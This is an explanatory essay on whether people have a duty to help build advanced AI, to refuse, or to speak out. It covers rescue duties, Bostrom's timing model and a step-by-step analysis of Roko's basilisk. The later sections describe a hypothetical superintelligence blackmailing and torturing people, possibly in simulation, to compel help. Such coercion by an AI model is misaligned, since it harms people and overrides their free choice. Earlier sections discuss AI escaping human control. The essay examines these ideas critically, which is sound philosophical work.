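# The ethical responsibilities of individuals who help build advanced AI or refuse to

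## The basic notions: contributing, withholding effort, and having a duty

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, which raises the question of whether the people who could help them have a duty to help, to refuse, or to speak out about what they know. Researchers face this question most directly, but customers, investors and voters also affect how fast and how carefully companies build AI.

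Suppose a researcher, Ruth, has a job offer from a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. She thinks the systems she would work on could advance medicine by decades. She also thinks there is perhaps a one in twenty chance that they or their successors would escape human control and kill most people. If she declines, she will keep teaching at a university. Some people at the frontier companies hold similar beliefs. The National reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of such a catastrophe within the next decade above 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over the same danger.

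### Ways of contributing and of withholding effort

At the company, Ruth might do capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more, or safety work, which aims to make them do what people intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. The two overlap in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

AI development needs labour, money, data, custom and political support. Withholding effort means declining to give any of these when one could.

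| What a person can give | Contributing | Withholding effort |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Research, engineering, chip design, building data centres | Declining an offer, resigning, or staying but refusing a particular project |
| Money | Buying shares in an AI company, or lending to it | Selling the shares, or choosing a fund that excludes such companies |
| Data | Writing or grading answers for training; letting a company train on one's chats | Turning down such work; opting out where the company allows it |
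| Custom | Paying for a subscription, or building a product on a company's model | Cancelling, or using another tool |
| Political support | Voting for candidates who want to speed up AI development | Voting for candidates who want to slow it down |

People can withhold only what they could give, so a violinist with no savings and no training in computing does not withhold research or investment. Withholding is also milder than opposition, since someone who sues a company or campaigns for a ban does more than decline to help. Few people only contribute or only withhold. Ruth, for example, could turn down the job and still pay every month for the company's chatbot.

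### Kinds of duty

A duty, or obligation, is a moral requirement. A person who fails to meet it without good enough justification acts wrongly. A weightier duty can override it, as when someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital. But not every small advantage overrides a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* observes that most people do not think slightly more good is enough to justify breaking a promise.

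Some duties are duties to help, such as a passer-by's duty to throw a life ring to a swimmer in trouble. Others are duties not to harm, such as the duty not to push someone into the water. In common-sense morality, the duty not to harm is stricter. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, see no difference in principle between harming and allowing harm.

The philosopher James Rachels used a pair of cases to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people judge Jones no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that harming is harder to justify than allowing harm, because the right against being harmed takes much more to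 override, but that the two can be equally bad when neither has any justification, as in these cases. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. If killing one of them would bring the boy back to life, Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for that purpose but not Jones.

Whether someone does harm or allows it does not depend on whether they move. An actor can ruin a performance by failing to turn up, and a benefactor can let a starving child die by phoning a lawyer to cancel a payment, although philosophers dispute how to classify such cases. So withholding effort need not count as merely allowing harm. An engineer who alone knows how to shut down a faulty AI system, and who walks out in the middle of a shift, may well do harm by leaving. A person can also do harm when the outcome was uncertain. A poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals kills the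 victim if the victim dies, even if there was a 20% chance that the poison would fail.

Duties also differ in who has them and to whom. A general duty is one that everyone has towards everyone. If you are in a bar and know that someone has poisoned your neighbour's drink, you must warn her, and so must anyone else in your position. Your seat and your knowledge make you able to carry out a duty that everyone shares. If you have promised a friend to remind him, whenever he reaches for a drink, that he gave up alcohol for Lent, you have a special duty to remind him. A stranger at the next table who could remind him equally well does not have this duty, because she made no such promise. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) traces special duties to who people are, how they are linked to others, and what they have done.

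A simple test for telling these duties apart is whether another person in the same position, with the same knowledge and power to act, would have the same duty. The test is awkward to apply to AI researchers because of their knowledge and skill. In a common, looser sense of "special duty", a researcher who spots a danger that outsiders could not see has a special duty to report it. On the stricter account, that researcher has the same duty to warn as everyone else, and is unusual only in being able to fulfil it.

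Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not required. The modern discussion began in 1958, when J. O. Urmson pointed out that the usual sorting of acts into required, indifferent and forbidden leaves out the soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. His act is admirable, but a comrade who stays where he is does nothing wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), a broad definition also includes small favours, such as helping a neighbour carry a sofa, while narrower ones cover only acts of real moral merit, often involving great sacrifice or risk.

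Some moral views hold that no act is supererogatory. Luther and Calvin denied that anyone could do more than God requires. A consequentialist who says that the right act is always the one with the best results must also treat the best act as required, however great the sacrifice. On such a view, if Ruth would do the most good by giving up a large salary, she has to give it up. On a view that allows for supererogation, others might admire her for giving it up and have no grounds for complaint if she kept it.

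### Wrongness and blame

Calling an act wrong is a judgment about the act, while blaming someone holds that person to account for it, and one can be warranted without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion. The person had no reason to expect the explosion and so may deserve no blame for it. A justification shows that an act was permissible, whereas an excuse removes some or all of the blame for an act that was still wrong.

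Blame depends heavily on what a person knew and cared about. Two engineers might do identical work on a system that later kills people, where the company hid the test results from one of them and the other read the results but didn't care. Philosophers who judge acts by what they bring about would say that if the work was wrong, it was wrong in both cases. Others judge an act by the evidence the person had at the time, and they may say that the deceived engineer did nothing wrong. A choice like Ruth's has to rest mostly on the evidence, since she must decide before anyone knows how things will turn out.

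### Self-interest and morality

A prudential reason, or reason of self-interest, counts in favour of an act because the act is good for the person who does it. Ruth has a prudential reason to take the job if it pays three times her present salary. Moral reasons are harder to define. In *Prudential and moral reasons*, Crisp proposes that they are reasons nobody can fully describe without moral words. Ruth's promise to see her present students through their degrees gives her a moral reason to stay, even if staying does her no good.

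A threat can give someone a strong prudential reason to act without giving him a duty to the person making it. A mugger with a knife gives his victim an excellent prudential reason to hand over a wallet, but the victim does not owe him the wallet and does him no wrong by running away. If the mugger threatens the victim's child instead, the victim also has a moral reason to hand it over, but that reason comes from what a parent owes a child.

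People use the word "ought" for both, which can hide this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes rational egoism from ethical egoism. Rational egoism holds that a person ought to do whatever best serves their own interest, where the "ought" need not be a moral one. Ethical egoism is the bolder claim that morality requires people to serve their own interest. An ethical egoist would accept that a sufficiently credible threat can create a moral duty to obey. Anyone else needs a further premise to get from "I will suffer if I refuse" to "it would be wrong to refuse". That step is important in assessing Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI would punish people who knew of it and did not help to create it.

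### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Ten years ago an offer like Ruth's raised mostly hypothetical worries, but AI systems have improved fast since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long human testers take to do them. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), the update found that models are still improving exponentially on tasks whose results a program can check, but fall short of people on tasks that require judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws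 on evidence from inside Anthropic, a frontier company, and concludes that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of this on trust.

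Progress on messier work is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, with humans still central to the work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from this kind of company data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Still, doubling the completion rate in seven months is fast, and the dispute is more about how advanced AI is than about whether it is advancing.

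Informed people disagree much more widely about the danger. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that date unusually early even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think in terms of a few years. Officials in the Trump administration resist limits on AI development and stress the race with China. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* takes its headline figure from an older survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that such numbers draw attention away from harms that AI already does, for instance to privacy and labour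 rights. Two people can therefore agree on every moral principle and still give Ruth opposite advice, because one puts the risk at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

### Four possible answers

Anyone with something to contribute or withhold, including Ruth, could reach one of four conclusions, each of which is compatible with a duty to speak out about the dangers.

1. One must help. People who are able to contribute to advanced AI have a duty to do so, and withholding effort is wrong unless something weightier justifies it.
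2. One must refuse. Contributing is wrong, at least while the risk remains as high as it is, and good pay or good intentions do not change that.
3. One may do either. Neither helping nor refusing is a duty, although one of them may be supererogatory, and people may let their own interests and tastes decide.
4. It depends on role and circumstances. Ruth might have a duty to turn down capabilities work and be free to accept safety work, while an employee who has promised to report dangers, or a customer with a monthly subscription, owes something else again.

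## The case for a duty to help build advanced AI

The main argument for a duty to help build advanced AI starts from the about 60 million deaths that occur each year, most of them from illness and old age. If AI could prevent many of these deaths, anyone who helps bring it about sooner saves lives, and anyone who could help but refuses lets people die. The argument appeals to the good that AI could do, unlike Roko's basilisk, which appeals to a threat. Its premises are as follows.

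1. Advanced AI could prevent a great many deaths.
2. Each delay in building it forgoes some of that benefit.
3. People who can prevent great harm at moderate cost to themselves must do so.
4. Some people can speed up the arrival of advanced AI at moderate cost.
5. So those people must help to build it.

The fourth premise is doubtful if a company that Ruth turns down would hire someone equally good instead. Suppose for now that her work would make some difference to the date.

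### The duty to rescue

The third premise derives from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer wrote it in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. He argued that if you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. More generally, he argued, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. It doesn't matter how far away the victim is. It also doesn't matter how many other people could help, since a child in a pond needs you just as much if several bystanders are doing nothing.

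That is the strong version of the principle, which Singer believes. A moderate version requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer thought even this version would make it wrong to buy clothes to look well dressed while others starve. Premise 3 lies between the two, because the strong version can require much more than a moderate sacrifice, while the moderate version excuses anyone who would have to give up something morally significant.

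For Singer, a sacrifice includes the rescuer's own losses, but also causing something comparably bad to happen or doing something wrong in itself, so his principle does not require anyone to save one child by pushing another into the water. This is a serious problem for the argument about AI. A one in twenty chance of killing most people is plainly of moral significance, so on the moderate version Ruth has no duty to build anything that carries that risk. On the strong version she might, but only if the deaths AI would prevent outweigh the deaths it risks.

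### What a year of delay costs

Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths from the day it arrives. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.37% of everyone alive. But the delay may also save lives if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Lowering the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). Among people now alive, the delay would therefore save more lives than it loses only if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.37 percentage points. That threshold would be 0.07 points if AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, and 0.73 if it prevented all of them.

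Ruth puts the risk at 5%, treated here for simplicity as the chance that everyone dies. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point and saves 41 million lives in expectation, 11 million more than the 30 million lost by waiting. If research removes only a twentieth, the delay saves about 20 million, which is less than the 30 million lost. So whether Ruth would save lives by speeding AI up depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows how to measure well. The same holds for small effects. Bringing AI forward by an hour would save about 3,400 people, but at the faster rate of safety progress, losing that hour of research would lead to about 4,700 deaths in expectation.

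This calculation treats all deaths alike, although many people who die in an ordinary year are old. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, each person it saved might gain 15 years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The bar would then be about 0.14 points. If AI could also make old people young again, an 80-year-old would gain as much as anyone else, and the bar would stay at 0.37.

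### Bostrom's model of the best timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out this kind of trade-off in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He asks when people should launch superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across most intellectual work, if they care only about those now alive. The paper surprised some readers because Bostrom had done much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence. Clark (2026) wrote in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445* that, according to the paper, superintelligence could be worth pursuing even at some risk of human extinction.

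Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, people now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If launching it now has a chance x of killing everyone, people can expect to live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

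These limits apply to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A duty to speed AI up depends on how now compares with later, so the more useful model is one in which safety research removes a fixed share of the risk each year while people go on dying. Bostrom's solution for the best delay t, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Take a risk of 20% and safety research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. The expression in brackets comes to 1.07 and the best delay is eight months. Here are some other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

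| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still worth waiting for. When research is very slow, waiting achieves so little that, in the model, even a 50% chance that everyone dies is worth accepting. But if people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best delay in the same case rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

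Bostrom's model also uses a death rate that is too high for short delays. The rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5% of people each year, more than three times the real figure of 0.73%. The higher rate is a reasonable average over several decades, since people now alive will grow old, but not for the next year or two. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then at the real death rate at least a short delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 6%. At the model's death rate, the risk has to be above about 19%. Many people who worry about AI put the risk between those two numbers.

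In a later model, Bostrom separates the time until superintelligence is ready from a pause between that point and its full deployment. He assumes that safety research would go fastest early in the pause, because researchers could finally study the real system. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and then at 25% a year for another year. The best plan is often to hurry towards superintelligence and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the technology would normally be ready in five years, the initial risk is 20%, and safety research removes a tenth of that risk each year in the meantime. If people could have the technology ready immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years sooner than they otherwise would have.

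This result supports a duty to do capabilities work more strongly than the others do. But it depends on a burst of safety progress that no one has yet seen, and on companies pausing to take advantage of it. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little room for any of them to pause alone. If Ruth expects her employer to skip the pause, she can't count the pause's benefits when she decides whether to help the company move faster.

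Bostrom does not claim that the models settle what governments should do. He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or could become a permanent ban. But he also suggests that if a medical breakthrough made people confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. The mathematician Häggström considers the paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

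Launching advanced AI sooner would also benefit some people more than others. Someone with a year to live may gain from an early launch even if the risk is high, while a healthy ten-year-old could wait decades. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the sick and the poor, favours launching sooner. If people have a duty to hurry, they owe it more to a dying patient than to the patient's grandchildren, who would face the same risk and have more to lose.

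### Counting future generations

The sums so far include only people already alive. If future people count too, the case for speed looks at first even stronger. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe if civilisation spread there. Even on a cautious estimate, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives.

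Yet Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible well-being, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom said that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, roughly because one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

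At that rate, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The threshold was more than three million times higher, at 0.37 percentage points, when only people now alive counted. A utilitarian of this kind may still have a duty to work on AI, but only to make a good outcome more likely. Speed matters mainly where it reduces danger, for example if superintelligence could protect people from engineered pandemics.

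The two papers are more compatible than they first appear. In 2003, Bostrom had already written that someone concerned only with existing people should care about speed as well as safety, since many of those people would otherwise die before they could benefit. The 2026 paper develops that point and leaves analysis that includes future generations for later.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether future people should count in this way. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) describes two main positions among those who think extinction would be bad. On "equivalence views", which Torres shares, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children. "Further-loss views" also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. Derek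 Parfit held a strong version, on which the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it is much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%.

Someone might take a position between these two, thinking that people's unborn descendants matter to some extent, or that the end of science and art would be a great loss, without counting trillions of possible lives. If the loss of the future makes extinction ten times as bad as the deaths alone, the bar for a year's delay is about 0.04 points. Even then, the case for hurrying is much weaker than the one based on people now alive.

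In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out things that existing people want, such as happy lives for their children or for the world not to end. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. A third replied that most people show little concern for the distant future, and cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the narrow view as correct overall, and meant it as part of a broader view. The objection about earlier generations seems decisive against relying on the narrow view alone, though it does not show that the deaths of people now alive matter little.

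### Whether failing to help is like killing

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen states the duty in its harshest form. In a 2023 essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quoted by 404 Media, he writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow its use in science and medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since proposed something close to that. As Bostrom notes, they call for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms.

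Murder ordinarily means killing someone intentionally, and an engineer who prefers to teach intends nobody's death. Consequentialists, who look only at results, might still consider a preventable death as bad as a killing. But they would also have to count the deaths that AI could cause, and Andreessen's conclusion would then depend on how those compare with the deaths it could prevent.

Andreessen's charge is also aimed at people who slow AI down, for example by campaigning for a ban. Holding back a swimmer on his way to save a child is closer to killing the child than staying on the bank is. But stopping a man from driving a lorry through a crowd to reach the pond would not be murder. If a regulator blocks a system because it might kill many people, calling this murder assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute.

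The argument for a duty to help does not depend on Andreessen's claim. Singer holds that it is wrong not to give to famine relief, but he doesn't call it killing. By "obligation" he means only what someone ought to do. He thinks people draw the line between duty and charity in the wrong place. Societies need rules against killing and theft to function, but they can get by without helping foreigners. Singer thinks this may explain why people treat aid as optional, but that it doesn't justify doing so.

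If doing harm is worse than allowing it, the case for building AI is weaker. Ruth would allow deaths by staying at her university, but if she helped to build a system that killed people, she would share in doing harm. If a death risked by building counts twice as much as a death allowed by waiting, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.18 points to be worthwhile.

### Building AI and bringing about its benefits

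A duty to rescue is a duty to get the child out of the pond by whatever acceptable means work. Singer faced a similar question about famine relief, which some people argued merely postpones starvation unless population growth slows. He answered that anyone who believed this should support population control, and had no excuse for doing nothing. In a later postscript, he added that aid should take whatever form is most effective.

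So someone who thinks companies are building AI too recklessly has the same duty as an enthusiast, but should look for another way to fulfill it. Slow AI progress may not be what holds medicine back. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach enough patients. If trials limit how quickly cures arrive, bringing AI forward by a year brings cures forward by less than a year, and someone who finds a way to run safe trials faster may save more lives than an AI engineer.

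Safety work can meet the duty too. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 820,000 people in expectation. AI that prevents half of all deaths would save the same number by arriving ten days earlier. Safety work also remains worthwhile on views that count future generations, where speed for its own sake matters very little. If Ruth could either improve safety or speed up AI, she would have a good reason to choose safety, provided that her work reduced the danger.

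### How much a duty to rescue can demand

Building advanced AI could take up most of a career, far longer than wading into a pond to save a child. Singer's strong principle requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause as much suffering to themselves or their dependants as it would prevent. Singer accepts that people ought to work full time to relieve preventable suffering while there is so much of it. Applied to AI, the principle might require a violinist with an unusual gift for mathematics to give up music and retrain as an engineer.

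Many people take this as a reason to reject the principle. According to Singer, Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson thought that a moral code should not be too demanding for ordinary people, who might otherwise stop obeying it. Singer replied that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect, and that this worry concerns what to demand of others, not what we ought to do ourselves. John Arthur objected that people are permitted to give their own interests extra weight because those interests are theirs. Singer rejected this as contrary to the impartiality of moral judgment, but admitted that the moderate principle was too easy to escape because people can insist that almost anything they want is morally significant.

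Premise 3 avoids most of this trouble because it requires only a moderate sacrifice. The violinist probably has no duty to help. Ruth has a weaker complaint, because the company would triple her salary. She would still have to leave her students before they finish their degrees and spend years on work that she thinks could kill people. The second burden may be heavy, but it comes from the danger of the work, not from any limit on how much good a person must do.

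People can also fulfill a duty to rescue by giving money. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, someone who gives it $50,000 a year saves ten people a year. AI that prevents half of all deaths would save about as many by arriving ten seconds sooner. On the strong principle, an engineer who could safely bring such AI forward by an hour would have to do so, unless she could do as much good in another way. On a principle that requires only a moderate sacrifice, people who already give up a good deal to save lives need not also build AI. Ruth could stay at her university, spend part of her time on safety research, and give a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity.

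## Roko's basilisk: the argument step by step and the objections to it

Roko's basilisk grew out of a discussion of the strain that giving away most of one's income puts on family and friends. In July 2010 a user called Roko published two posts about this strain on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build a certain kind of AI, though many people now know it as a reason to help build AI.

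### Roko's two posts

In the first post, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, Roko argued that people who give heavily to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) suffer socially for it. Markets pay people for work that others find useful, but nothing similar rewards charity. Billions of people each gain too little from the donation to notice. The donor's partner, children and friends lose much more, so friends find the donor odd and potential partners stay away.

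Roko's evidence was thin. He mentioned his family's disapproval, an unnamed person in the field whose partner wanted them to do less of this work, and some research on status, happiness and courtship. One commenter replied that partners and friends resent anything that takes up a person's time, charitable or not. Roko answered that this supported his point, since what is best for the donor still differs from what does the most good. He accepted that someone who gave 5% of their income to an ordinary charity might do very well.

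The second post, a day later, described a possible threat that pushes donors the other way. Roko wrote that if all went well and people built a benevolent superintelligence, it might have precommitted, or bound itself in advance, to punish donors who had known about existential risks but given less than all of their disposable income. People who had ignored the problem would enjoy the new world. But it might be "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers", according to a passage quoted in *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site scathing about LessWrong. Roko suggested that this fraction would be the least generous half. The AI might be especially inclined to punish people who had thought of this possibility, because they were best able to anticipate its behaviour. The argument is therefore named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a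 glance.

Roko suggested that donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, he reasoned, some version of the buyer would win, so the buyer would have kept their side of the bargain. His main conclusion, however, was that people should never build a powerful AI with the goal Yudkowsky had proposed, and should instead build one that could not threaten people trying to reduce existential risk. Most other users rejected the argument, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years.

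The popular version of the argument spread later on other websites. In both versions, an AI would punish people who held back. Roko concluded that nobody should build it, whereas the popular version assumes that someone will build it anyway, so everyone who has heard of it should help in order to be spared. Roko's AI would punish people for not giving money to reduce existential risk, rather than for not helping to build it. Reducing existential risk is closer to safety work than to capabilities work.

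### Choosing when someone has predicted you

A threat from the future looks absurd, because nothing an AI does later can change what donors did earlier. Roko tried to get around this problem with ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The standard starting point is Newcomb's problem. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the $1 million in the closed box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000.

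Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, the rational choice is to take both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and you gain an extra $1,000 either way. Yet people who take both boxes average $11,000, while people who take only the closed one average $990,000.

The same conflict arises in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. You and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you get $1 million each, and if you both defect, you get $1,000 each. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Your choice has no effect on your twin's, and defecting earns you $1,000 more whatever your twin does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But your twin reasons exactly as you do, so if you both follow that advice, you each get $1,000 instead of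 $1 million.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats a choice as the result of reasoning that may happen in several places, such as your head, your twin's head and a predictor's model of you. Under the theory, you choose by asking what would happen if that reasoning came out differently in all those places at once. You therefore cooperate with your twin and take only the closed box. Functional decision theory is a later theory in the same family.

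Causal decision theory remains the most popular view among specialists, and its defenders reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. The newer theories require people to imagine a fixed procedure giving an answer other than the one it gives, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

LessWrong's account of the argument gives an example of how a future program, Bob, might threaten Alice, who is alive now. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that someone will run it, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob does not exist yet and has sent her no message. This is acausal blackmail, a supposed threat that works only because the victim predicts the threatener's behaviour.

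If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would regard Alice's choice as already made and would spend nothing on punishing her. Alice could see that in his code and keep her money. If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he may reason that his decision will match the one Alice predicted from her model of him, so she would have paid him if he is the kind of agent who punishes.

### The premises

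Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will build a superintelligence with enough power to do more or less what it wants.
2. Its goal will be humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for an AI aim based on what humanity would want on reflection.
3. That goal gives it a reason to want people to have done more to bring it about, since people suffer and die until it exists.
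4. It follows something like timeless decision theory, so it may punish people for the sake of the effect that foreseeing the punishment had on them.
5. Some people today can predict it well enough for their choices to depend on whether it will really punish.
6. It can punish those people, if necessary by simulating them, and they care about the simulation as they care about themselves.
7. The extra help it gets in this way is worth more to it than the cost of the punishment, including the suffering.
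8. So it will punish people who knew about it and held back.

The third premise has some utilitarian logic behind it. If AI prevented half of all deaths, its arrival one minute earlier would save about 57 people. If one donor's fear of punishment brought it forward by that minute, a crude utilitarian sum might favour frightening the donor. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

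Yudkowsky replied that an AI that served human values would not use torture or blackmail, because both are contrary to what people value. He put the chance of a benevolent AI using them at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different AI. He and Roko disagreed about whether an AI meant to serve human values would punish people, but neither wanted to build one that would.

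The argument uses simulations because the AI may arrive after the donor has died. Yudkowsky and many others on LessWrong think of a mind as a pattern of information, so they believe a faithful copy of you running on a computer would be you. *Roko's basilisk* objects that the threat has no force against people who reject this view, and that the data needed to reconstruct a dead person no longer exists. But if superintelligence arrives within a few decades, many of the people it might want to punish will still be alive, and it will not need copies of them. People might also dread the torture of a simulated being without believing that they are that being. So the argument can work without most of premise 6.

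### What the AI would gain by punishing

Yudkowsky set out his main objections on Reddit in 2014. The most obvious is that once the AI exists, people have already either donated or not, so torturing those who didn't uses up resources and gains nothing.

He admitted that this assumes causal decision theory. In a case from Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers to take him to the city if he pays her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so a causal decision theorist would not pay. He therefore could not honestly promise to, and would probably die in the desert. Someone who follows functional decision theory would pay, and so he gets the lift. An agent that keeps its promises after they have stopped being useful might also carry out its threats after they have stopped being useful.

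However, the AI would have to reason like this from the start. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that begins with causal decision theory and can rewrite itself. It would change how it responds to predictions that others make after the rewrite, because its new behaviour can cause those predictions, but it would still treat earlier predictions as fixed. Roko's donors made their predictions before the AI existed, so an AI that started with causal decision theory would see no point in punishing them, however much it later improved itself.

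Suppose that the AI does reason in the timeless way. Let carrying out the threat cost it 1 for each person it punishes, and let a person's compliance be worth 100. If people comply with probability p when they face a real threat, and would otherwise do nothing, the threat is worth

100p − (1 − p) = 101p − 1

per person, since the AI has to punish only those who refuse.

| Share of people who comply | Value of the threat per person |
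|---|---|
| 90% | 89.9 |
| 10% | 9.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 0% | −1 |

Suppose the AI gains 100 units of value from each person who complies with its threat and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes for refusing. The threat then benefits the AI overall if more than 1 person in 101 complies. If people refuse such threats as a policy, the AI always loses 1 unit per person, so it has no reason to threaten them. A benevolent AI would also have to count the victim's suffering as a loss. If that raises the loss from each punishment to 1,000 units, more than about 91% of people have to comply before the threat benefits the AI.

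### Whether anyone can predict the AI well enough

These figures assume that people comply because the AI really will punish them. If they comply merely because they believe it will, the AI can get the same compliance without punishing anyone. People could rule this out only if they knew the AI's reasoning in enough detail to recognise a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

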